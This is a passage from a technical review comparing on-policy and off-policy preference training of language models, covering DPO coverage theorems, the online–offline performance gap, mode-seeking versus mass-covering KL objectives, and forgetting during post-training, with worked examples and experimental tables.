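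The first batch is equally informative in both columns because the starting policy wrote it. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the second batch. With samples from the starting policy alone, reaching an error of 0.08 would take more than 60,000 pairs. The on-policy error stops falling after three or four rounds, since the coefficient is then close to 1 and only larger batches can reduce the error further. With 40 pairs per round instead of 200, the formula gives an error of 3.2 after the first round, no better than at the start. The theorem applies only above a minimum batch size, which grows with $C(R)$.

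### How much the theorem promises

In Kim and colleagues' summary, reaching an acceptable error of $\varepsilon$ takes $C/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs with a fixed dataset and $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with on-policy DPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 10,000$C$ and 4.6$C$ pairs, so the fixed dataset needs about 2,200 times as many.

The actual reduction can be smaller than that factor, because the full on-policy result is the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, and better coverage doesn't lower the second term. With $R = 10$ and $C = 1{,}000$, a fixed dataset needs 10 million pairs and on-policy DPO needs 1 million, a tenfold reduction. With $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, the reduction is about 1,450-fold. Large reductions therefore require a starting policy with very poor coverage.

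The formulas also leave out constants, logarithms and the number of features. The batch size in the theorem contains the factor $52e^{4\beta R}$, which is about 2,800 when $\beta R = 1$, as large as the predicted saving. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but the proofs don't show how many labels would be needed in practice.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions. The features must stay fixed during training, but fine-tuning normally changes a language model's internal features. Some setting of the weights must produce the optimal policy exactly. Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards, and each round must find the exact minimum of the DPO loss within the allowed region. The optimal policy's responses must vary in every direction of the feature space. Coverage must also worsen in a regular way with distance, which the bound $e^{2r}$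 always does. The lower bound for fixed datasets describes a worst case, in which the starting policy almost never produces some response that the optimal policy produces about as often as the others.

On-policy sampling does not help find a good response that the policy almost never samples. Kim and colleagues cite proofs by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues that any learner starting from the initial policy may need roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient before it learns anything useful. If the policy writes the best response once in a million samples, a batch of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing it. A batch without it gives training no signal to raise its probability, unless similar responses in the batch provide one. The next batch is just as unlikely to contain it.

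Kim and colleagues propose a partly off-policy remedy for this. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance so that its responses can be used to estimate the weights in every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the optimal one. The method is only theoretical for now, because choosing the fixed distribution requires a calculation over every prompt and response. But it shows that the benefit comes from informative comparisons, which the policy's own samples provide only if the policy already produces good responses often enough.

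### Experiments with new labels

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy DPO on Reddit summaries. They trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and used a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters in place of a human labeller. In the on-policy run, the current policy wrote two new summaries of every post in each of five rounds. The off-policy run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. GPT-5 mini compared each run's summaries with those of the starting model. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the on-policy runs improved quickly and by much more, while the off-policy runs levelled off early and declined after the first pass.

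The initial model wrote both responses in every off-policy pair, and the current policy wrote both in every on-policy pair. Because no pair combined responses from different models, provenance cues can't explain the gap between the two runs.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the on-policy run received five times as many distinct responses and labels, while the off-policy run repeated the same pairs and may have overfitted to them. A third run with five different batches, all sampled from the initial model, would have separated the value of updated samples from the value of more data. It would also have matched the theorem, which compares the two approaches by the total number of labelled pairs.

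Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat, again with a reward model as labeller.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% | 43.5% |

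Three passes over off-policy data did better than one on-policy round, but on-policy training finished about four points ahead with the length adjustment and two without it. Neither method was consistently better on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Kim and colleagues imply that the base model wrote the off-policy pairs here too, but they don't say so explicitly, so the summarization experiment is better evidence against provenance cues.

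### Some pairs are more useful than others

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) count training steps rather than labels, as Kim and colleagues do. They assume that the policy has a separate parameter for each response and that every step uses the exact gradient, so a shortage of data has no effect. They define the error for a pair of responses as the difference between its true reward gap and its implicit reward gap.

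When the pairs come uniformly from all possible responses, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. Shi and colleagues propose mixing uniform pairs with pairs in which one response comes from a distribution tilted towards high rewards and the other from a distribution tilted towards low rewards. When the true rewards are unknown, the current implicit rewards replace them. With this mixture, the error shrinks quadratically, so each step roughly squares it. Going from 0.1 to 0.00000001 takes three squarings, but about 31 multiplications by 0.588.

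The difference comes from the shape of the sigmoid. DPO corrects errors in predicted preference probabilities, and an error in the reward gap changes the probability less when the gap $z$ is large, because the sigmoid is flatter there. The mixture gives each pair a total weight of $2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$, exactly the reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope, so the distortion cancels to first order. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so the weights range only from 4 to about 5.1. The effect of such mild reweighting could easily be lost in the noise of real training. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only linear convergence, down to an error level that depends on the noise.

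They map both ordinary DPO and DPO on the policy's own samples onto the slower uniform case, so in this theory sampling from the policy does not by itself speed up convergence. That doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, whose advantage comes from learning more from each label. The theory uses exact gradients, so the amount learned per label plays no part in it. A practical version of the mixed sampler beat ordinary DPO by over 7.4% on SafeRLHF and by 5.4% on a second dataset.

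### When on-policy training makes coverage worse

The coverage improvement principle is a result about one algorithm with large batches. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy training can also reduce coverage. The paper studies REINFORCE, which learns from numerical rewards rather than preference pairs. It measures coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, which is one divided by the probability of writing one, and averages this number over prompts.

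An invented example shows how training can raise the average reward while reducing coverage of the best response. The best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%. A second response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%. A hundred poor responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining 20%. REINFORCE raises a response's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.74. The best response's score rises by 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 and the second's by 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.752, but the probability of the best response falls to 19.7% because the second response is sampled more often and its score rises more.

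In the problem Huang and colleagues construct, this decline goes much further. The starting policy needs at most six samples on average to produce an optimal response. During training that number becomes exponentially large, even as the average reward rises steadily. Training then stalls, since a response with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. It occurs even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent it, because any penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy also permits the collapse.

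To fix this, they repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest policy. The penalty can then be strong, which keeps each stage of training short and easy, and the policy can still move a long way over several stages.

Kim and colleagues advise against such resets in on-policy DPO. If every round solved its own KL-penalized problem exactly, $K$ rounds with resets would produce a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(Kr/\beta)$, which concentrates on the single highest-reward response as $K$ grows. They tested REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and resets its reference policy. Its length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The decline is small, and the two groups have different goals, with Huang and colleagues seeking the highest possible reward and Kim and colleagues seeking one particular distribution that balances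 reward against distance from the initial model. The choice matters more when the reward model has errors, because resets can then concentrate the policy on a response that the reward model scores too highly.

### Sampling without new labels

In standard RLHF, a reward model trained on the original comparisons labels the new samples. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that these samples can't add information about what people prefer. They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't create information about its source. The reward model is a processed form of the comparisons, and the policy's samples contain no new human judgments. The reward model already determines the optimal policy, so with enough computing power one could in principle calculate that policy without sampling.

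They also prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as DPO's implicit reward and both methods find their exact optimum. This holds for any dataset size and coverage, because both methods fit the same likelihood to the same comparisons, and writing the reward in a different form doesn't change the best fit. The separation that Song and colleagues proved depends on bounding the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so the two no longer represent the same reward functions.

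Experiments nevertheless show a gap. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, starting the reward model and the DPO policy from the same checkpoint and training both on the same human comparisons. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. With the same optimizer, settings and number of training steps, this online version of DPO beat ordinary DPO. It also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO. When they reduced the number of human comparisons, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points. However, taking the best and worst of 25 summaries widens the difference in quality within each pair, so the experiment changes more than the source of the responses.

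### Coverage, quality and authorship as causes of the gap

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested several possible causes of the gap in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained small T5 models with IPO on four preference datasets. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the true preferences, and a smaller preference model trained on those labels judged the online policy's samples. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training.

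To test coverage, the DeepMind team saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline, so only the order of the data differed. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled pairs barely improved on ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena, it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply once the order was random enough.

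Coverage theorems can't explain why the order of the training data would matter, because they assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which doesn't depend on order. The shuffling result suggests that a pair helps most when it resembles what the policy generates at that point in training. The result doesn't rule out coverage as one cause, and it comes from models that were small even for 2024.

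The amount of data doesn't explain the gap well either. Swamy and colleagues added prompts until they had nearly three times as many on-policy pairs, and the win rate hardly changed. They also doubt that DPO's weak control over its distance from the reference policy fully explains the gap, because their online and offline runs used the same form of regularization and HyPO still did worse than PPO.

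The DeepMind team's test of data quality is also evidence about authorship. The team had a policy from the end of online training write both responses in every pair, labelled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter model, and trained the starting policy on them offline. The starting policy improved only slightly and remained far worse than the policy that had written the data. If provenance cues were the only problem with offline data, these pairs should have worked well, because they were high quality and both responses came from a later version of the model being trained. However, a heavily trained policy may write two very similar responses, which leaves little to learn from comparing them. Pairs from a source close to the starting policy did help.

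The main experiment by Swamy and colleagues used human comparisons of responses from a variety of models. In another experiment, they replaced this dataset with one in which the starting model wrote both responses and GPT-4o chose the better one. Online DPO from the starting model then only matched ordinary DPO. Provenance cues could explain why the gap disappeared, because the new dataset had no pairs written by two different models. But coverage and distribution shift could explain it equally well, because the starting model had written all the responses in the new dataset.

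A further online round, starting from the policy that DPO had trained on this dataset, still raised the win rate without any new labels from GPT-4o. In each pair used before or during that round, both responses came from the same model, so the gain can't have come from removing provenance cues. This makes the result harder to explain by authorship alone.

### A reward may be easier to learn than a policy

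Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that, for many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. They suggest that a reward model trained on limited data tends to learn a fairly simple rule for judging responses. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies. Both methods start with the same information, but searching the smaller set requires less of it. The advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons.

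DPO's implicit reward doesn't escape the harder problem, even though it is mathematically a reward. An ordinary reward model scores a finished response. DPO has to express the same preferences through the probability of each next token, and that probability depends on every way the response could continue. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token, a policy that is optimal for reward $r$, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, must encode

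$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} \exp\big(r(y)\big)$$

The value of a summary's first word depends on all the summaries that could begin with it. Computing $Q$ from $r$ therefore requires solving the reinforcement learning problem, after which the policy is just a softmax of $Q$.

Their measurements fit this account. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than models that scored a response by adding up its token log-probabilities, and including DPO's reference policy in the score made the predictions even worse. The models ranked the same way when each picked the best of many new responses. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of the same size, as one would expect if the rule for judging summaries is simple.

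The DeepMind experiments also found that separate preference models were more accurate than policies used as classifiers. But among offline policies, accuracy on the preference dataset had little relation to win rate, and the online policies wrote the best responses despite being right less than half the time on that dataset. On Swamy and colleagues' account, the model that labels the samples needs to be accurate, but the policy doesn't need to classify old pairs well.

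Their account predicts that online training should stop helping when writing is no harder than judging, and they tested this on two such tasks. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, and an online round after DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human reference summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. A model that knew the reference text well enough to judge could copy it. An online round brought no improvement on this second task, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

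Other explanations could also account for some of these results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model has no access to the hidden reference text for a new summary task, so its ROUGE-L labels may have been poor. Provenance cues are a less likely reason for the contrast with earlier results. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, GPT-4o for the two-word summaries and the policy for ROUGE-L, but an online round had still helped with full-length summaries when the starting model wrote every pair.

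### Part of the gain without new samples

If a good part of the online advantage comes from the reward model, that part should be achievable without any sampling. Zhang tested this with a method called DP3O, which trains a separate preference model on the stored pairs, then runs DPO on the same pairs with the preference model's probabilities mixed into the labels. Suppose the preference model estimates that the preferred response had a 60% chance of winning. Ordinary DPO treats the label as certain and keeps pushing the gap between implicit rewards wider. With an equal mix of the label and the estimate, DP3O aims for a preference probability of 80%. With the estimate alone, it aims for 60%, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of only 0.41.

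Zhang trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using a larger reward model's preferences as the ground truth. The separate preference model and the DPO policy started from the same checkpoint, but the separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. When Zhang flipped labels at random, DPO's implicit model memorized the flipped labels and the separate model did not, which supports the idea that the implicit reward is more flexible.

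The table gives average win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset. The last two columns give results after Zhang flipped 30% or 45% of the training labels.

| Method | New responses | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | no | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
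| Iterative DPO, three rounds | yes | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closes about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It uses the same stored pairs as DPO, so that gain cannot come from fresh samples or a change in authorship. A method that distilled the implicit reward of a DPO model did worse, so soft labels alone are not enough. DP3O still trails iterative DPO by nearly five points, although Zhang describes the two as comparable. The remaining gap may come from on-policy sampling, from choosing the best and worst of several responses, or from both.

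The columns with flipped labels show how much repeated sampling depends on the labeller. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO beat ordinary DPO but fell behind DP3O. With 45% flipped, its win rate was 19.3% after one round, 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three. At that level the preference model was barely better than chance, but iterative DPO treated its choices as certain. Each round therefore trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes, with no new human labels to correct them.

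## Mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives

The source of the responses can also affect which changes training makes first. Tajwar and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling makes training minimize reverse KL, which moves probability onto a few good responses sooner than supervised learning does. Here KL compares the policy $\pi$ with the target of training, usually the optimal policy $\pi^*$, rather than with the reference policy as in the earlier formulas. Forward KL is therefore $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ and reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$.

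### Fitting one peak to two

Suppose responses lie along a line and the target has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The policy can only be a single normal curve, and training adjusts its centre and width. The table compares two such policies.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One wide peak at 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
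| One narrow peak at 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it is large if the policy almost never gives responses that are common under the target. The narrow peak misses half of the target, so its forward KL is very large. The wide peak has the lowest forward KL of any single peak, but it puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2%. A language model with this problem would often give poor responses that fall between two good ones.

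Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses. At the narrow peak, the policy's density is about twice the target's, which adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the divergence, and ignoring the other peak adds nothing more. Researchers therefore call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

### The same optimum by different paths

Each KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so a policy that can represent $\pi^*$ exactly has the same optimum under both. Any difference must come from limited capacity, finite data and training, or the path training takes. Tajwar and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the path, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

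They analyse a policy with a separate score for each response and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. One step of gradient descent changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\text{forward KL: } \pi^*(y) - \pi(y)$$

$$\text{reverse KL: } \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)\right]$$

The reverse KL update contains the factor $\pi(y)$, so the probability of a response that the policy rarely gives changes slowly. Under certain conditions, a theorem shows that if the optimal policy gives two responses the same high probability and the current policy gives both a much lower one, reverse KL favours the response that is already more likely.

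An example with invented numbers shows the effect over several steps. The optimal policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.45 each and all other responses a total of 0.10. The policy being trained starts with 0.10 on A and 0.01 on B. The table shows the results of both updates with a learning rate of 1, treating the other responses as a single response.

| Step | Forward KL, A | Forward KL, B | Reverse KL, A | Reverse KL, B |
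|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Training with reverse KL first puts too much probability on A, then moves some of it to B. If training stopped at step 10, the reverse KL policy would give A about 15 times as often as B, while the other policy would give both answers about equally often, even though both were converging to the same optimum.

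However, mode-seeking doesn't necessarily lead to more reward. At step 3, A and B together have a probability of 0.60 under forward KL and 0.61 under reverse KL. By step 10, they have 0.85 under forward KL and 0.80 under reverse KL. The theorem describes how training divides probability between responses, but it doesn't show that reverse KL reaches a given reward sooner. The forward KL update also assumes access to samples from the optimal policy, which developers don't have.

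### Which training methods are mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues divide methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they include a negative gradient. They argue that either feature makes a method mode-seeking.

For on-policy reinforcement learning, this follows from the objective. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

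The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing reverse KL from the optimal policy. The proof also assumes that supervised methods trained on fresh samples from the policy optimize this objective.

The argument is weaker for negative gradients. Lowering the score of a rejected response frees probability, and a softmax gives most of it to responses that are already likely. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that offline methods such as DPO do not minimize reverse KL. They prove that, for some choice of preferred and rejected responses, a negative gradient widens the gap between the two log-probabilities at least as much as training on preferred responses alone. The proof doesn't cover every dataset, and the preferred response can also lose probability.

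Offline supervised learning minimizes forward KL, but often towards a target other than $\pi^*$. Suppose both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the reference policy, and let $w(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats another sample from that policy. The preferred response is then $y$ with probability $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$. Since $w(y) \le 1$, a model that perfectly imitates the preferred responses can at most double the probability of any response. If the best response has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, imitation can raise it to at most 0.002.

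The optimal policy for the RLHF objective can far more than double the probability of the best response. If that response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives it a probability of about 96%. A comparison between DPO and imitation of preferred responses therefore varies the target policy as well as the form of the update. Fresh samples ease the limit on imitation, because each new round of sampling and imitation can double the probability again.

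### Experiments with likely and unlikely good responses

If this account is right, on-policy sampling and negative gradients should help most when the best responses are improbable under the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues first tested this on a bandit problem, in which a model gives one response and receives a reward. The prompt was one token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response was ten tokens long. One reward function was highest for responses that the reference policy rarely gave, and another was highest for responses it favoured. The algorithms received the exact rewards, so errors in a reward model could not affect the results.

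With the total number of samples fixed, frequently drawing small batches improved the policy faster than drawing large batches that became stale. As predicted, stale samples did much less harm when the reference policy already favoured the best responses. Among offline methods, IPO, which has a negative gradient, achieved a better balance of reward and KL than imitating the best of several responses. Adding a negative gradient to the imitation method removed most of the difference.

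They then fine-tuned language models on artificial preferences about length. In one task, shorter was always better. In a second, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the reference policy already tended to produce. In a third, shorter was again better, but 95% of the responses in the preference data had been cut short, so the data was unlike the reference policy's output.

When the best length was the average one, DPO, supervised learning and on-policy methods did about equally well, and fresher samples made little difference. The table gives results for the other two tasks and for the bandit problem in which the best responses were improbable. The contrastive method is IPO for the bandit and DPO for the language models. Reward-weighted regression is supervised learning that gives more weight to high-reward responses.

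| Method | Bandit reward (higher is better) | Length, ordinary data (lower is better) | Length, shortened data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO or DPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy IPO or DPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy reward-weighted regression | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |

These figures support on-policy sampling less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On the ordinary length data, offline and on-policy DPO reached the same result, although the on-policy run took 0.4 hours instead of 1.3. Offline DPO also produced shorter responses than on-policy PPO on both length tasks. On the shortened data, offline DPO averaged 11.8 with a spread of 14.0, so its runs varied greatly. The bandit result is clearer, with a gain of 0.10 and spreads of 0.04 or less. The reference policy generated the offline bandit data, so provenance cues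 can't explain that gain.

In a more realistic test, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated two responses to each prompt in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. A reward model trained on these pairs scored new samples. Both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression achieved higher rewards with fresher samples. The initial model generated every response in the reward model's training data, so these gains can't come from removing mixed-generator pairs either.

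The pattern across tasks fits the mode-seeking prediction, but better coverage should produce much the same pattern, since fresh samples contain more of the rare good responses as the policy improves. The length experiments therefore don't show whether mode-seeking updates or better coverage produced the benefit.

### One DPO loss for both kinds of data

DPO uses the same loss for on-policy and off-policy pairs, and both kinds of training include a negative gradient. Mode-seeking from the negative gradient may explain why DPO beats supervised learning, but only the effect of sampling could explain why DPO does better on one source of pairs than on another.

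That effect is easy to calculate at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that both responses come from, and let $w_\mu(y)$ be the chance that $y$ beats another response from $\mu$. For a policy with a separate score for each response, the average change in the score of $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,\big(2w_\mu(y) - 1\big)$$

If $\mu$ is the current policy, REINFORCE with the win rate as its reward would make the same update. On-policy DPO therefore begins like on-policy reinforcement learning and makes its largest changes to responses the policy already gives often. If another model wrote the pairs, DPO makes its largest changes to that model's common responses instead.

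Suppose the policy gives a mediocre response half the time and it wins 60% of its comparisons. An excellent response wins 90%, but the policy gives it only 1% of the time. The first update raises the mediocre response's score by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the excellent one's by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the data came from another model that gave the excellent response 30% of the time, and it still won 90%, its score would rise by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 30 times as much.

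According to the mode-seeking account, on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are rare, but on-policy updates are slowest for rare responses. As with coverage, repeated sampling resolves this difficulty only if the policy already generates the best responses often enough.

### On-policy data with and without negative examples

Varying on-policy sampling and negative gradients separately can show which of them matters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, but they measured forgetting, the loss of existing abilities as a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on chemistry questions, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

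| | With negative examples | Without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Fixed data | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other samples for the same prompt, so it lowers the probability of poor responses. 1–0 Reinforce trains only on the correct samples. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy.

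The two on-policy methods behaved alike, and SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. At the same accuracy on the chemistry questions, the on-policy methods forgot less and stayed closer to the initial model in KL. Negative examples made little difference. Tajwar and colleagues group on-policy sampling and negative examples together as mode-seeking, but the two had different effects on forgetting.

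The comparison is flawed as a test of preference data because SimPO's correct responses came from the supervised dataset and its incorrect ones from an external model, so features of authorship could have distinguished them. No run used only pairs in which one unrelated model wrote both responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the policy. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A a probability of 0.3, correct answer B 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6. Keeping only correct samples gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. Among all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy, log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. If a supervised dataset contained only answer B, a policy that imitated it perfectly would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3.

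In their theorem, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards is a series of such minimum-distance steps, and it reaches the closest policy that is always correct. Plain gradient steps on separate scores are mode-seeking too, but they don't necessarily reach that policy. In the example, the first step would raise A's score by 0.18 and B's by 0.06, which would move probability towards A and away from the 75–25 split.

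How much the model forgot depended more on where the data led it than on the training algorithm. In a small image-classification problem, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the initial model's predictions. A model trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. On-policy sampling was therefore unnecessary when a fixed dataset led to a solution close to the initial model.

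### Policies with one peak and with several

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that whether mode-seeking increases forgetting depends on how many peaks the policy has. In the standard picture, it should increase forgetting because a policy that moves to a new peak leaves the old one.

Their simulation uses normal curves on a line. The desired policy has an old peak at −3, representing existing knowledge, and a new peak at 3.5, representing the new task. Forward KL training used samples from the new peak, while reverse KL training used the policy's own samples. They stopped training when the policy's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

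| Starting policy | Old overlap lost, forward KL | Old overlap lost, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One peak, near the old one | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two peaks, one near the old one and one at 0.5 | 0.12 | almost none |

When the policy had one peak, learning the new task meant moving that peak away from the old task, and reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When the policy had two peaks, reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old peak almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peak case. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when they placed the spare peak farther from the new task, so the protection depends on the policy already having some behaviour near the new task.

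They also trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points. The gain is the improvement on the task used for training, and the drop is the average decline on other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement. A larger Llama model generated the data for supervised fine-tuning.

| Training task | Supervised: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
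|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Rewards were 0 or 1, and this version of REINFORCE did not compare them with an average, so its reward term never pushed down wrong answers, whereas GRPO's did. The two methods forgot similarly little, but GRPO learned far more on the arithmetic puzzles. The similar forgetting agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues, and GRPO's greater learning is consistent with the claim by Tajwar and colleagues that negative gradients speed up learning. GRPO also rescales its rewards, so negative gradients may not account for the whole gain.

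Chen and colleagues found that forgetting was severe even when models trained on their own correct responses, if those responses were sampled only once, before training. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 using data from the larger model and 0.3 using GRPO. In separate runs on Qwen models, drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented forgetting.

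*RL's Razor* implies that training on correct samples from the initial model should lead to the successful policy closest to that model. But this training moved the Llama model a KL of 39.3 from its starting point, about ten times as far as GRPO did (4.1). The model may have memorized the stored responses, since each prompt had at most five and training passed over them twice. Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and KL from the initial model, so KL explains only part of the forgetting.

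### The direction of KL and the choice of target

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) turn this two-peaked picture into theorems. Their policy gives the old peak a weight $\beta$ (here a mixture weight, not the KL penalty) and the new peak a weight $1-\beta$. If training minimizes forward KL using only new data, the best value of $\beta$ is zero, even when both peaks already have the right shape. When the peaks don't overlap and the new peak has the right shape, the loss is simply

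$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{new}}\|\pi_\beta) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

When the old peak has a weight of 0.75, the loss is 1.39, and any reduction in that weight lowers it. Reverse KL towards a mixture of both peaks is instead lowest when the policy gives the old peak its correct share. If the old peak is already right, the pressure on it has an upper bound that shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. That factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

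The two objectives differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL. The forward KL target contains only the new task, while the reverse KL target contains both the old and new tasks. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that forward KL keeps the old peak if the training data includes old examples. If 20% of the data is old, the optimal weight on the old peak is 20%. Reverse KL with only the new peak in its target would remove the old peak, just as forward KL does, because either divergence reaches zero only when the policy matches its target. In this model, the target determines whether the optimal policy forgets the old task, and the direction of KL affects how training reaches that policy.

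On-policy sampling can also miss rare examples. If the old peak has a weight of 0.01, a batch of 64 samples from the policy has a 53% chance of containing no old example. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose adding a small share of stored old examples and reweighting the batch so that the average update stays the same. With a 5% share, the chance falls to 2%. The partly off-policy batches that Kim and colleagues proposed similarly reduce the risk of missing rare good responses.

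### From forgetting to preference gains

The forgetting experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and their measurements provide little evidence about how much on-policy pairs improve responses to the training prompts. The finding about distance is more relevant, because the RLHF objective subtracts a penalty for reverse KL. If on-policy training reaches the same reward while staying closer to the reference policy, it scores better on that objective.

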